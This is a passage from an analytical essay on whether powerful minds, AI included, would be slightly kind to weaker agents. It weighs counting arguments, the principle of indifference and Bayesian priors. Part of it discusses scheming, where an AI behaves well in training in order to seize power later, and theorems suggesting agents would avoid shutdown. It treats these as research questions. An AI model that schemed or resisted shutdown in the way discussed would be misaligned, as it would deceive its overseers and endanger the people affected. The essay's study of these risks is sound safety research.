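He doesn't assume that the utilities of different outcomes are independent, or that every utility function is equally likely.

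Tarsney uses the definition to study power-seeking, but its symmetry also gives a quick result about kindness. Suppose there are *N* outcomes and *m* of them are good for weaker agents. Take any two outcomes, A and B. For every utility function that puts A at the top, there is an equally likely one with the utilities of A and B swapped, which puts B at the top. So every outcome has the same chance of being the agent's favorite, namely 1/*N* (if the agent breaks ties at random). The chance that its favorite is one of the *m* good outcomes is therefore

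*m*/*N*

This chance can easily be tiny. If we describe the world by twelve features, such as the temperature and the amount of oxygen in the air, and each has ten possible settings, then *N* is a trillion. If weaker agents need every feature at one particular setting, *m* is 1 and the chance is one in a trillion. If they can live with two settings of each feature, *m* is 2^12, or 4,096, and the chance is about four in a billion.

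Adding features that the weaker agents don't care about, such as the color of a distant moon, doesn't change *m*/*N*, because it multiplies *m* and *N* by the same factor. But if we list only two outcomes, "the weaker agents do well" and "they don't", *m*/*N* is one half. The formula doesn't specify which list to use, which is a serious problem for anyone who wants to treat *m*/*N* as a probability.

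An agent's favorite outcome might be one of the *m* good ones by luck, leaving weaker agents in peace for reasons that have nothing to do with them. But if an agent's only goal is to help weaker agents, its favorite outcome must be one of the good ones. So the chance that a random agent is wholly kind is at most *m*/*N*.

In *An even deeper atheism*, Carlsmith describes a problem known as "extremal Goodhart", which gives a reason to doubt that an agent with almost the right goal would choose something fairly good. Two goals may favour the same choices in familiar situations but different ones when a powerful agent searches a much larger set of possibilities. The best outcome by the slightly wrong goal may then be no better, by the right goal, than an outcome picked at random. If so, *m*/*N* would also apply to minds that were nearly kind.

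Carlsmith doesn't think this argument is conclusive, since someone would have to explain when and why the agreement breaks down. He also notes that it may prove too much. Two utilitarians with slightly different ideas of perfect pleasure would each regard the other's ideal universe as nearly worthless, and by the same reasoning most humans would be squiggle maximizers from each other's point of view. He thinks many humans would do far better than that.

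### A whole goal or a small part of one

Christiano was asking whether a mind would be at least slightly kind, not whether it would be wholly kind. Hardly anyone has music as their only goal in life, but most people spend some time or money on it. Similarly, kindness could very often be a small part of what a mind wants even if it is almost never the whole goal. Describing kindness as a share of "generic preferences" makes it easy to confuse how often it is a mind's whole goal with how often it is a small part of what a mind wants.

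Suppose that in one population of minds, one in a trillion cares only about kindness and the rest don't care about it at all, while in another, every mind devotes a trillionth of its resources to kindness. The average degree of kindness is a trillionth in both. A weaker species that meets a mind from the first population will almost certainly find no kindness, but one that meets a mind from the second will certainly find a little. If a trillionth of a mind's resources is enough to keep the species alive, the average is almost useless for estimating its chances of survival.

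If *a* is the average degree of kindness among possible minds, then by Markov's inequality the fraction of minds whose degree is at least *t* can't be more than *a*/*t*. If *a* and *t* are both a trillionth, the limit is 1, so every mind could be kind enough. If the average is a thousandth of a trillionth, at most one mind in a thousand can reach a trillionth. Someone who uses the squiggle argument against Christiano therefore has to show that the average is *far* below a trillionth, or argue about small amounts in some other way.

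We need further assumptions to use Tarsney's random utility functions to estimate how common a small kind part is. A random ranking of outcomes isn't divided into parts, so it has no obvious "kind part" to measure. We would have to assume that the agent's utility is a sum of separate terms, and decide how many terms there are, how their weights vary, and how likely each one is to be about what weaker agents want. If there is only one term, it is the whole goal, so a small kind part is as rare as a wholly kind goal. With a billion varied terms, a small kind part could be quite common.

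Description length gives somewhat more support to the claim that kindness is rare even as a small part of a mind's goals. Describing a goal such as "make squiggles, but give a trillionth of the weight to what existing agents want" takes the bits for squiggles, the bits for kindness, and a few more for the weight. If kindness needs 40 bits, adding it makes the goal about a trillion times less likely, however little weight it gets. But this assumes that minds tend to have goals with very short descriptions. Human preferences don't seem to, and Yudkowsky himself allows that an AI's might be even more complicated.

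Yudkowsky and Soares also argue against expecting an AI to be slightly kind, in a way that doesn't depend on drawing goals at random. The supplement to If Anyone Builds It distinguishes an AI that has some human values from one that has all of them at a low weight. The second AI might eventually attend to us, once it had satisfied its other wants. An AI with drives that only resemble curiosity and a love of nature might not, although people could call it partly aligned.

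Yudkowsky and Soares then consider an AI that picks up a slight preference for almost every concept it meets, and so might want "free people getting what they want" as one preference among millions or billions. Humans can be a bit like this. The book has a parable about aliens who care about the right number of stones in a nest, and Yudkowsky and Soares think there is a decent chance that some reader will carry forty-one stones indoors to prove a point about how varied human values are. They doubt that AI systems will work this way, because they suspect it is a human quirk connected with peer pressure and our tribal past. Even if they are wrong about that, they expect the AI's other preferences to distort its preference for free people getting what they want. These claims about how minds form and how preferences interact may be right, but counting possible goals does not support them.

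### Leaning toward weaker agents or against them

Symmetry also implies that an agent is as likely to lean toward weaker agents as against them, which is awkward for both sides. Suppose that outcomes come in pairs that are alike except that weaker agents get what they want in only one of the two. An agent's leaning is how much more it likes the outcome in which they get what they want, averaged over all the pairs. Swapping the utilities within every pair turns a leaning toward the weaker agents into an equally strong leaning against them, and a symmetric distribution makes the two equally likely.

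So unless exact balance is common, about half of all random agents lean at least slightly toward weaker agents, which is far more than one in a trillion. But the other half lean against them. Such a leaning is also much less than kindness, because it may be an accident of averaging over a huge number of pairs, and it need not affect which outcome the agent likes best.

Description length has nearly the same symmetry. "Prevent what the existing agents want" is barely longer than "do what the existing agents want". Armstrong and Mindermann show something similar about inferring a person's preferences from their behavior. A person who is fairly good at getting what they want behaves exactly like someone who wants the opposite and is correspondingly bad at getting it. The two explanations are about equally complex, so we can't tell which is right by preferring the simpler one.

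Slight malice in a powerful mind could decide a weaker species' fate as easily as slight kindness could, because the mind would give up so little by acting on either. Christiano set spite aside to keep the question narrow, but anyone who expects a little kindness because minds pick up random drives should expect a little malice about as often. Yudkowsky and Soares make the same point in a footnote, where they say that an AI that absorbed preferences from human writing would care about Hell about as much as Heaven, unless it somehow favored the things people speak well of. To expect more kindness than malice, we need a reason why the processes that produce minds would favor kindness, which would contradict the premise that nothing general favors it.

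## Whether probabilities over possible preferences can be set a priori

Kindness can be one of many possibilities without being improbable, just as a popular password is one of many possible strings but is chosen far more often than most. To conclude that kindness is unlikely because it is one of many possibilities, we have to assume that the possibilities are about equally likely, or at least that kindness isn't much likelier than the rest.

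People usually defend this assumption with the principle of indifference, which says that if you have no reason to think one possibility more likely than another, you should give them equal probability. The philosopher Michael Huemer defends a version of it in *Explanationist Aid for the Theory of Inductive Logic* (2009). He argues that if probability measures how much reason you have to believe something, then equal reasons mean equal probabilities.

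In an example of Huemer's, a stranger tells you that he has a playing card in his pocket. Most people would put the chance that it is the four of clubs at 1/52. You could also reason that the card is a three, a four or something else, give each of these a third, and then split the fours evenly into clubs and other suits, which makes the chance 1/6. Hardly anyone is tempted by the second answer, because the 52 cards are plainly the natural units, but some problems have several natural sets of units.

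### Bertrand's chord

The French mathematician Joseph Bertrand published the most famous of these problems in 1889. An equilateral triangle sits inside a circle, with its corners touching the circle. If a chord, a straight line joining two points on the circle, is drawn at random, how likely is it to be longer than a side of the triangle?

- You could pick two random points on the circle and join them. Turn the triangle so that one corner sits on the first point. The chord is longer than a side if the second point lands on the arc between the other two corners. That arc is a third of the circle, so the answer is 1/3.
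- You could pick a random distance along a radius and draw the chord that crosses the radius there at a right angle. The triangle's sides are half a radius from the center, and chords get longer toward the center. The chord is therefore longer than a side if it crosses the inner half of the radius, and the answer is 1/2.
- You could pick a random spot inside the circle and draw the chord that has its midpoint there. The spot has to be less than half a radius from the center. A circle with half the radius has a quarter of the area, so the answer is 1/4.

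Each method treats its cases as equally likely, but the cases are pairs of endpoints in one method, distances from the centre in another and midpoints in the third. The principle of indifference doesn't determine which to use. We could choose between them if we knew how someone drew the chord. If they spun a pointer twice to choose the two ends, for example, the answer would be 1/3.

### Dividing up the possible minds

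The same thing happens with minds. Imagine an animal with two genetic switches. One determines whether adults look after young animals, and the other whether they can tell their own young from others. If the first switch is off, adults ignore all young, whether the second is on or off. If both are on, they look after only their own. If only the first is on, they look after any young they find, which we can count as kindness for this example.

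In this example, one of the three possible sets of preferences is kind, so kindness has a probability of 1/3 if we give each set equal probability. One of the four possible genomes leads to kindness, so the probability is 1/4 if we give each genome equal probability instead. If animals that ignore their young leave no descendants, only two genomes survive, one of them kind, and giving each surviving genome equal probability makes it 1/2.

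The gaps could be much wider for real minds. If we give equal probability to every computer program of a certain length, a goal's probability is proportional to the number of programs that produce it. If we count genomes instead, the probability depends on how a growing brain turns genes into motives, and nobody can infer a species' attitude to strangers from its DNA. For trained AI systems, we could count the ways a system might behave, the internal settings that would produce those behaviors, or the training runs that would lead to those settings. We have no reason to expect these counts to agree.

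Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, gives an example of how easily one can change the result of counting possible preferences. A theorem by the AI researcher Alexander Turner and his colleagues implies that most ways of assigning rewards to an agent's possible states would lead it to avoid being shut down, because shutdown is a single state and staying on leads to many. Thorstad replaces the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a huge network of harmless states that the agent can never leave, where it does things like count sheep. By the same reasoning, most ways of assigning rewards now favor Dreamland. You could reply that a sensible agent would see all the sheep-counting states as much the same, but then you can't draw conclusions from the number of states.

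Counting possible preferences also can't tell us which are likely when there are infinitely many on each side. In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow proves that for any two acts with different expected consequences, infinitely many possible sets of desires favor the first and infinitely many favor the second. To say anything about likelihood, he has to put a probability distribution on the desires. He assumes that we expect every possible world to satisfy the agent equally well, that our uncertainty is symmetric around that expected value, and that learning how much the agent likes one world tells us nothing about how much it likes another. The last assumption is convenient but doesn't fit the minds we know, since someone who would enjoy a world with a thousand gardens would probably enjoy one with a thousand and one.

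Tarsney doesn't assume independence, and he looks for results that hold under every distribution that meets his conditions. For example, he proves that if one of two positions offers every option the other does and more, a random agent is more likely than not to choose it. We can know this a priori, but the proof doesn't show how far the probability exceeds one half.

Tarsney's conditions do not determine how probable kindness is. With a trillion possible outcomes, for example, nearly every agent in one population could adore a single outcome and find the rest about equally worthless, while nearly every agent in another could detest a single outcome and find the rest about equally good. Both populations can meet the conditions, as long as each outcome is equally likely to be the one singled out and every other kind of utility function occurs occasionally.

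If we pick an outcome in which weaker agents live in peace, the chance that an agent in the first population likes it nearly as much as its favorite is about one in a trillion. An agent in the second population almost certainly does. Agents in the second population aren't kind, but they would lose so little by sparing the weak that even a faint preference for doing so could decide what they do. We can't learn which population is more like the real one by treating all outcomes alike.

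### The networks that should have memorized

Although we can't check how many possible minds are kind, we can test similar reasoning about neural networks, which are programs whose behavior depends on a large set of adjustable numbers. Training changes these numbers until the network does well on a set of examples. In *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, Nora Belrose and Quentin Pope (2024) use such a test against an argument about scheming, in which an AI behaves well in training only as a way to gain power later. The argument, which they take from Carlsmith's report on scheming, is that almost any goal could lead an AI to scheme, while a well-behaved AI that isn't scheming needs a fairly specific goal, so there are "more" schemers and we should expect training to produce one.

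Belrose and Pope construct a parallel argument about overfitting, which is when a network fits its training examples without learning the pattern behind them. A network has to compute a fairly specific function to get new examples right, while one that only memorizes can give any output on them. More networks therefore memorize than generalize, so training should produce one that memorizes.

Their example is a network that other researchers trained to add pairs of four-digit numbers. There are 100 million possible pairs and 19,999 possible sums, so the number of ways to assign a sum to every pair is

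19,999^100,000,000 ≈ 10^430,100,828

The researchers trained the network on only 992 problems. About 10^430,096,561 of the possible functions get all of those right, and nearly all of them give nonsense everywhere else. Belrose and Pope report that the share of these functions that would get more than half of the new problems right was too small for standard high-precision software to compute. Calculated with logarithms, it is roughly one in 10^185,000,000. Yet the network learned to add numbers it hadn't seen.

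Networks can represent the bad functions. Belrose and Pope cite work by Tom Goldstein and colleagues, who deliberately trained networks to do well on the training examples and badly on everything else. These networks got less than 53% of new cases right, where guessing would get 50%. Ordinary training from a nearby starting point produced a network that got 98.5% right. The bad networks are often close to good ones, but ordinary training doesn't find them.

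### Carlsmith's reply

Carlsmith agreed that his argument wasn't rigorous, but he didn't think the overfitting example refuted it. He thought that, before seeing any evidence, someone who knew nothing about how training works could quite reasonably have given overfitting a substantial probability. Overfitting didn't happen, but reasonable estimates often turn out wrong.

Carlsmith compared the problem to guessing where a man called Bob had dinner. Bob's town has a thousand Chinese restaurants, a hundred Mexican ones and one Indian one, and you know nothing about his tastes. Carlsmith would give a large probability to a Chinese restaurant. Suppose you then learn that Bob went golfing last week, although the town has ten times as many movie theaters as golf courses. Bob evidently doesn't always choose the most common option, but Carlsmith doubted that this should change your guess about dinner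 very much.

The example is persuasive partly because restaurants stay open only if people eat in them, so a thousand Chinese restaurants are good evidence that people in Bob's town like Chinese food. But a goal can be possible even if no mind has it. Counting possible goals is therefore like counting imaginary Chinese restaurants, which wouldn't help you predict what Bob will eat for dinner.

Carlsmith posed a harder case for critics of the principle of indifference. Suppose one of the thousand people in a town is a murderer. The chance that it is Mortimer P. Snodgrass, one of the residents, seems to be about one in a thousand, even though nobody designed the town to give each resident an equal chance of being the murderer, as people design dice. Carlsmith said that anyone who rejects the principle should explain why we spread our probabilities in cases like this, and then show why the explanation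 doesn't apply to an AI's goals.

Several commenters on Belrose and Pope's essay also objected that it counts functions, when it should count settings of the internal numbers that training adjusts in a network. Many more settings produce simple functions than complicated ones, so counting settings makes addition look less improbable. One commenter said that counting and simplicity amount to the same thing, because a short description leaves more bits free to take any value.

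Another commenter asked what counting adds once we weight everything by simplicity. If you flip a biased coin a thousand times and get 600 heads, you can be confident that its chance of heads is close to 60%, even though almost all the other values you could name are wrong. The arithmetic seems right to me, but it doesn't settle which goals are simple enough to get most of the weight.

The essay is about scheming in trained networks, and only part of it carries over to kindness. Counting possible unkind minds is no better a guide to what evolution or training will produce than counting memorizing functions was. The addition network's success shows that training favors functions that fit the pattern in the examples. Whether this leads to kindness depends on the examples, so the result isn't evidence that minds tend to be kind. Refuting an argument for scheming also doesn't make scheming very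 unlikely. Belrose and Pope put the chance of it arising spontaneously at perhaps 0.1% or less, but they need evidence about what training favors to support a number that low, and they only sketch that evidence.

### Indifference about causes

Huemer tries to rescue the principle of indifference by restricting it. In one of his examples, Sue takes between one and two hours to drive 100 miles. If we treat all durations as equally likely, the probability that she took less than an hour and a half is 1/2. But her average speed was between 50 and 100 miles an hour, and she took less than an hour and a half if it was above about 67. If we treat all speeds as equally likely, the probability is 2/3.

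Huemer proposes applying the principle to whatever comes first in the order of explanation. For instance, causes come before their effects, and parts come before the whole. Sue's speed explains how long she took, so we should treat the speeds as equally likely and answer 2/3.

This could help someone who counts goals, because if an AI's goals explain its behavior, we might be entitled to spread our probabilities evenly over goals but not over behaviors. The comparison with overfitting would then fail. Belrose and Pope think this picture requires a mind with a separate "goal slot", whose contents you could swap without changing the rest of the mind. They don't expect training to produce such a mind, because a general-purpose engine that can serve any goal takes a lot of resources to build and maintain. In their view, a goal is a convenient description of a pattern in behavior, so behavior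 is more basic than goals.

Carlsmith replied that goals do explain some behavior. For example, he buys a ticket to New York because he wants to go there. That is hard to deny, but it isn't enough to save the counting argument, because a mind's goals also have causes, such as its genes, upbringing or training. Under Huemer's rule, we would apply indifference to those causes, or to whatever explains them in turn. We would then still have to work out how often they lead to kindness.

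### Why tiny amounts are hard to predict

Christiano's reason for calling the *a priori* argument a guess was that evolution would hardly select against such small degrees of kindness. A rule of thumb in population genetics lets us check this. Selection outweighs chance only if a trait changes reproductive success by more than about

1/(2*N*)

where *N* is the effective size of the breeding population. For much of human prehistory *N* was around 10,000, which makes the threshold about one in 20,000. If spending a trillionth of your resources on the weak lowers your reproductive success by about a trillionth, the effect is 50 million times too small for selection to remove it. Even a millionth is 50 times too small.

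So we can't argue that evolution would have eliminated such faint kindness as wasteful. Whether a species has it depends on inductive biases, meaning what the species' genes and brains happen to produce along with the traits that selection does favor.

The calculation has two limits. A motive that reduces fitness by a trillionth on average might have to be much stronger to exist in a brain at all, and then selection could act on it. Also, a trait that selection doesn't remove still needs something to produce it. Selection wouldn't remove a faint preference for prime numbers of pebbles, but we don't expect many species to have one.

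### In defense of a priori reasoning

If we rejected all reasoning of this kind, we would lose too much. In *Simplicity and indifference*, Schwarz imagines a murder that only the gardener, the butler or the cook could have committed. With no other evidence, it would be unreasonable to be sure the gardener did it, and Schwarz thinks some principle of indifference has to explain why.

He also shows why it can't be the naive one. Suppose there are 1,000 ravens, each either black or white, and the first 100 you see are black. If you give equal probability to every way of coloring the other 900, the chance that they are all black is 2^(−900), or about one in 10^271. You could learn nothing about the other ravens from the ones you had seen. Schwarz argues that to learn from experience, we have to give simpler hypotheses more probability, and treat hypotheses alike only when they are equally simple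 and equally specific.

On this view, a preference for simplicity isn't arbitrary like the choice between endpoints and midpoints, because everyone who expects the sun to rise tomorrow already relies on something like it. Schwarz accepts that simplicity depends on the language we use to describe things, so we would need a privileged language to measure it, but he says this is a problem for any account of learning. Almost any sensible language gives the same prediction about the color of ravens, though, while the estimates for kindness ranged from about one in 500,000 to less than one in 10^22, depending on how we supposed the mind's concepts were encoded.

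The other part of the defense is that ignorance doesn't make a specific outcome likely. Gallow mentions an AI that only wants to dance the Macarena. You can reject every way of counting goals and still think this improbable. It would be silly to give it 50% because the AI either wants to dance the Macarena or doesn't, and the same is true of kindness. Anyone who expects a mind to be kind needs some reason to think that the process that made it would make it kind.

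Yudkowsky and Soares make this demand in the online supplement to their book. In *Maybe no matter what goal you train on, you get kindness out?*, they return to Soares's point that other traits could have done for our ancestors what kindness did, just as a submarine moves through water without swimming. This argument is about how minds develop, so it doesn't depend on counting goals.

That makes the accusation in SE Gyges's *Counting Arguments and AI* (2026) partly unfair. Gyges says that the case for near-certain AI doom is essentially a counting argument, like the creationist claim that a working protein is too improbable to have evolved. The creationist multiplies the odds against each part of the protein, as though it had to appear all at once, but evolution modifies proteins that already work. The proteins we use to see red and green are about 96% alike, so getting from one to the other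 is fairly easy. Gyges thinks AI developers similarly start from human data and existing systems rather than drawing minds at random.

Gyges has evidence that people have made the counting argument. In 2013, Yudkowsky wrote that a superintelligence with a "randomly generated utility function" would do nothing we see as worthwhile, because it would be unlikely to hit on the right preferences by accident. But the comparison with proteins supports less than Gyges wants. Selection finds working proteins because animals with broken ones die. For the comparison to apply to kindness, we would need to know that the way minds are made similarly favors kindness, or at least produces it as a side effect.

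Thorstad has a more modest version of the objection. He would rather help an old lady across the street than rob her. Adding other crimes he could commit against her, such as blackmail or murder, increases the number of possible value functions that favor a crime. But it doesn't make him more likely to commit one, because his values are explained by his upbringing and his capacity to learn. He thinks the same could be true of an intelligent AI with reasonably good training, though this assumes that training would shape what the AI values as well as what it knows.

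### What this leaves of the number

We can know a priori that minds without any kindness are possible and that intelligence alone doesn't guarantee kindness. That is a good reason not to assume a powerful mind will be kind. We can also make comparisons, such as Tarsney's, that hold under a wide range of probability distributions. But we can't derive a probability like one in a trillion this way, because the figure would mostly reflect how we chose to divide up the possibilities.

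Being unsure about the right division also makes such an extreme figure hard to defend. Suppose you are 99% confident in a way of dividing minds that makes one in a trillion at least slightly kind, and you give the remaining 1% to a way that makes one in four slightly kind. Your overall probability that a given mind is slightly kind is

0.99 × 10^(−12) + 0.01 × 0.25 ≈ 0.0025

or about one in 400. Even to keep it below two in a trillion, you would have to give the more generous division a probability of less than about four in a trillion.

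The calculation supports a higher figure for kindness only if we have some reason to take seriously a division of minds that makes kindness common. A defender of the low figure can show this by doing the same calculation for the desire to dance the Macarena, since nobody should give a 1% probability to the idea that a quarter of all minds have that desire. The defender could also reply that hardly any ways of dividing up minds make kindness so common, but this reply is weaker because it is another counting argument, about ways of dividing up minds.

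None of this refutes Soares, who was around 90% confident that an AI's form of caring wouldn't save us. That confidence doesn't require a probability as low as one in a trillion, since one in 400 would be more than low enough. But the 90% is still a judgment about how minds come to have their preferences, and people who know the same mathematics can reasonably disagree with it.

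## How far one example should move the estimate

We can't work out *a priori* how common kindness is, but we can ask how much the human example should change our beliefs about it. Let *p* be the unknown fraction of intelligent species whose degree of kindness is at least a millionth. Humans meet this threshold on all but the strictest definitions of kindness, which gives us one success in one trial.

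We assume for now that humans were drawn at random from all intelligent species, and we leave aside whether we could have observed anything else. If a fraction *p* of those species are kind, the chance of drawing a kind one is also *p*. To apply Bayes's rule, we therefore multiply the prior probability of each value of *p* by *p*, then scale the results so that they add up to one. This raises the probability of large values of *p* and nearly eliminates that of tiny ones.

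### Laplace's rule of succession

The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace worked on this kind of problem in 1774. He assumed that before the first trial, every value of *p* between 0 and 1 is equally likely. As Wagenmakers, Zabell and Gronau (2023), in *J. B. S. Haldane's Rule of Succession*, explain, if all *n* trials so far have been successes, the probability that the next one will be a success is then

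(*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2)

With one success, this is 2/3.

To see where the answer comes from, suppose that *p* has eleven equally likely values, 0, 10%, 20% and so on up to 100%. If we draw a kind species, we multiply each value's probability by the value itself. After that, 100% is ten times as likely as 10%, and 0 is impossible. The new average of *p* is 70%. With 101 evenly spaced values it is 67%, and it gets closer to 2/3 as we add more.

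According to Zabell (1989), the rule assumes that the trials are independent and that all values of *p* are equally likely at the start. The second assumption matters a lot here because it implies only a one-in-a-trillion chance that *p* is below a trillionth. Anybody who accepts it has therefore nearly ruled out extreme rarity before looking at humans.

Astronomers have faced the same problem with the origin of life. Some argued that life must be fairly common on planets like ours because it arose so early on Earth. Spiegel and Turner (2011), in *Bayesian analysis of the astrobiological implications of life's early emergence on Earth*, showed that one such argument depended almost entirely on an unstated uniform prior. Someone who thinks kindness is extremely rare could fairly make the same objection to the figure of 2/3.

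### Not knowing the order of magnitude

We can give extreme rarity more weight by spreading the prior evenly over orders of magnitude. There are twelve factors of ten between a trillionth and 1, and each gets a twelfth of the probability. So *p* is as likely to be between one and ten trillionths as between 10% and 100%. Spiegel and Turner prefer this kind of prior for the origin of life, because it suits someone who doesn't know even roughly how rare something is.

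This prior leans heavily toward rarity. Half of it is on values of *p* below one in a million, and three quarters is on values below one in a thousand. The probability density at each value is proportional to 1/*p*, and the average works out as

1/ln(10^12) ≈ 1/27.6 ≈ 3.6%

So before looking at humans, we would give a randomly chosen species about a 3.6% chance of being kind.

When we draw a kind species, we multiply the density by *p*. This cancels the 1/*p*, so every value of *p* between a trillionth and 1 becomes equally likely. The average value of *p* rises to about 50%. The probability that *p* is below one in a thousand falls from 75% to about 0.1%, and the probability that it is below one in a million falls from 50% to one in a million.

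Choosing a trillionth as the lowest value makes little difference to the estimate after the observation. If we start the range at a trillionth of a trillionth, the average before the observation is 1.8% instead of 3.6%, but the average afterwards is still about 50%.

These numbers are close to the ones Soares used when he tried to paraphrase Christiano's argument. In his paraphrase, having seen kindness arise once, we might start with about a 50% chance that it will arise again. Arguments about the peculiarities of human development might lower that to 10%, but they shouldn't lower it to 0.1%, especially for very weak preferences.

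We can estimate how good those arguments would have to be by comparing them with further observations. Starting from the even spread that the human example leaves us with, the chance that the next species is kind after we have also found *k* unkind ones is

1/(*k* + 2)

An argument that takes us from 50% to 10% therefore moves the estimate as much as finding eight unkind species in a row. To take us from 50% to 0.1%, it would have to match finding 998 in a row. An argument could be that strong in principle, but only if it rested on a detailed understanding of how species come to be kind.

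### Starting out nearly certain that kindness is rare

Somebody who finds kindness as arbitrary as squiggles may think that even an even spread over orders of magnitude is too generous. Suppose they are 99.9% sure that one species in a trillion is kind, and give the remaining 0.1% to the possibility that one in ten is. Multiplying each prior by its likelihood gives

- one in a trillion: 0.999 × 10^(−12) ≈ 10^(−12)
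- one in ten: 0.001 × 0.1 = 10^(−4)

They should now give "one in a trillion" a probability of 10^(−12) divided by the sum of the two, or about one in a hundred million. One example should therefore move them from being almost certain that kindness is extremely rare to being almost certain that it isn't.

To end up undecided between "one in ten" and extreme rarity, they would have had to give "one in ten" a prior of only about one in a hundred billion. To remain 99% sure of extreme rarity, they would have needed a prior of about one in ten trillion. Soares doesn't seem to have been nearly that confident, since he thought there was plausibly at least a one-in-a-thousand chance that an AI would warp existing humans instead of killing them.

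Someone could also resist the example with a prior that increasingly favors rarity without settling on one value. Balbi and Lingam (2023) use such a prior in *Beyond Mediocrity*, their study of how common life is. Each tenfold range of values gets ten times as much probability as the range above it. If we apply this to kindness, again with a trillionth as the lowest value, about 90% of the prior falls between one and ten trillionths, and its average is about three in a hundred billion.

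This pessimist's prior density is proportional to 1/*p*², so multiplying it by *p* leaves 1/*p*. After one example, the pessimist believes what the person with the even spread over orders of magnitude believed before seeing any. Their estimate of the chance that a species is kind has risen more than a billionfold, to 3.6%, but they still give even odds that *p* is below one in a million.

Balbi and Lingam focus on the lower limit of *p*, meaning the lowest value that someone can't rule out with 95% confidence. One of their calculations assumes that life has arisen on at least one of ten habitable planets. For someone who starts with the even spread over orders of magnitude, this evidence raises the limit from about five in a quadrillion to 1.5%. The pessimist's limit rises only from about one to five in a quadrillion. So after one example, a pessimist can keep the idea of extreme rarity but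 shouldn't be confident about it.

An even steeper prior would take more evidence to overcome. But to defend one, you would need a reason to think that each step toward greater rarity is ten or a hundred times as likely as the step before. Counting possible minds doesn't provide that reason, because the count depends on how we divide them up.

### From the average mind to the unusual one

The argument that kindness is as arbitrary as squiggles concerns an average share of preferences, while *p* is a fraction of minds. Markov's inequality implies that if the average is below a trillionth, at most one mind in a million can devote at least a millionth of its resources to kindness.

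Humans devote more than a millionth of their resources to kindness. If they are a fair sample of the minds in question, and those minds devote less than a trillionth on average, then the chance of drawing one that devotes more than a millionth was at most one in a million. This bound doesn't require a prior over *p*.

We need a prior to say how probable each option is. Suppose you were 99.9% sure that minds on average devote less than a trillionth of their resources to kindness, and gave the other 0.1% to the possibility that a tenth of all minds devote at least a millionth. The human example should lower your 99.9% to about 1% at most. The drop is smaller than in the calculation with one species in a trillion because Markov's inequality allows for the case most favorable to the squiggle argument, in which a few minds have nearly all the kindness. If humans devote a thousandth of their resources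 instead of a millionth, the upper limit on the share of minds as kind as humans falls from one in a million to one in a billion.

### What one example leaves open

One example is much less useful for choosing between moderate values of *p*. The chance of drawing a kind species equals the share of species that are kind, so the example favors 95% over 5% by a factor of 19, and 60% over 30% by a factor of only 2. By comparison, it favors one in ten over one in a trillion by a factor of a hundred billion.

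Someone with decent reasons could therefore believe that 5% of evolved species are kind without being very surprised that humans are kind. Christiano took Yudkowsky to hold roughly this view about aliens, but to give AI systems a close to zero chance of being kind. Another commenter in the thread thought 5% sounded about right for aliens, and a different one said Christiano had persuaded them to go somewhat higher. The participants may disagree less about how many evolved species are kind than about whether evolved species are evidence about AI.

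Soares also doubted that humans count as a success. If we count them as a failure, the average for someone with the even spread over orders of magnitude falls from 3.6% to about 1.9%. If you are 50% sure that humans count, even after thinking about how people behave, you should average the two results:

0.5 × 50% + 0.5 × 1.9% ≈ 26%

If you are only 10% sure that humans meet the definition of kindness, your estimate is about 7%. Doubts about the definition can greatly reduce the effect of the human example, but the estimate becomes tiny only if you are very confident that humans don't meet it.

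### When one example should hardly matter

Whether a single case is too little evidence, as in the objection Christiano expected, depends on what you believed before.

| Prior for *p* | Chance a species is kind, before | After one kind species | Probability then left on *p* below one in a thousand |
|---|---|---|---|
| All values equally likely | 50% | 67% | One in a million |
| Spread evenly over orders of magnitude | 3.6% | 50% | 0.1% |
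| Each lower factor of ten gets ten times as much | 3 in 100 billion | 3.6% | 75% |
| 99.9% on one in a trillion, 0.1% on one in ten | 0.01% | 10% | One in 100 million |
| Certainty that *p* is one in a trillion | One in a trillion | One in a trillion | 100% |

For a fair sample, the average rises by the variance of the prior (a measure of its spread) divided by the old average. If you are certain of one value of *p*, the variance is zero and the average doesn't change.

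*Ap distribution* (2024), an essay on an idea of the physicist E. T. Jaynes, illustrates this with two coins. You know that the first is fair and that the second always lands the same way up, but you don't know which way. The chance of heads on the first flip is 50% for each coin. After one head, the chance of another is still 50% for the first coin but 100% for the second.

Suppose a friend buys a single lottery ticket and wins. If you know that only one of ten million tickets wins, you conclude that your friend was lucky and don't expect the next ticket to win. But if you know nothing about the lottery, you should suspect that it has many prizes. To dismiss the human example as luck, we would need to know how minds become kind about as well as we know how lotteries work, not just guess that kindness is rare.

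One case should sometimes change our beliefs more than Laplace's rule implies. In a paper on prior probabilities, Jaynes imagines finding a jar of an unknown compound in a laboratory, with no idea whether it dissolves in water. If one small sample dissolves, we conclude that the rest will too, although the rule gives only a 2/3 chance for the next sample. We are right to be more confident because we know that samples of the same compound behave alike.

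The British scientist J. B. S. Haldane allowed for this in 1932 by giving half of the prior to the possibility that every case is a success and spreading the other half evenly over all values of *p*. Wagenmakers and colleagues show that, with this prior, the chance of a second success after one success is 8/9. They also describe a version that favors neither side, with a quarter of the prior on "all", a quarter on "none" and the remaining half spread evenly. There, one success raises the chance of another from 1/2 to 5/6.

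If kindness were like solubility, so that either every intelligent species had some or none did, the human example would show that they all do. We have little reason to think species are as uniform as samples of a chemical. But Jaynes points out that Laplace's uniform prior is like already having seen one success and one failure, and we don't know that any intelligent species lacks kindness.

### Choosing the reference class

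A single case should also have little effect if it comes from the wrong reference class, the group we treat it as a sample of. Balbi and Lingam ask what Earth is typical of. It may well be typical of planets just like Earth, but that is true by definition, so we learn nothing from it. It is less typical of planets in general. Even the Sun is unusual, because most stars in the galaxy are smaller and live longer.

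Humans can be treated as a sample of primates, of social animals, of intelligent species that evolved, or of all possible minds. Even if they are a fair sample of evolved intelligent species, they may not be a fair sample of all possible minds, just as a name drawn from the Lisbon telephone book is a poor guide to names in Osaka. So someone can accept every calculation about evolved species and still deny that much follows about other kinds of minds.

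How much follows depends on how closely we think the two groups are related. Suppose that you spread your prior for each group evenly over orders of magnitude, and think there is a 10% chance that kindness is equally common in both. Otherwise, you think the two frequencies have nothing to do with each other. After seeing one kind species from the evolved group, your estimate for a mind from the other group should be

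0.1 × 50% + 0.9 × 3.6% ≈ 8%

This is about twice the original 3.6%, but well short of 50%. Someone who rejects the example altogether has to be very sure that the two groups are unrelated. That position is harder to hold alongside the argument that kindness is rare among *all* minds because it is one arbitrary goal among many. An evolved mind is a reasonable test of that argument unless the argument excludes evolved minds, in which case someone has to explain what makes them different.

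### Why billions of humans count as one example

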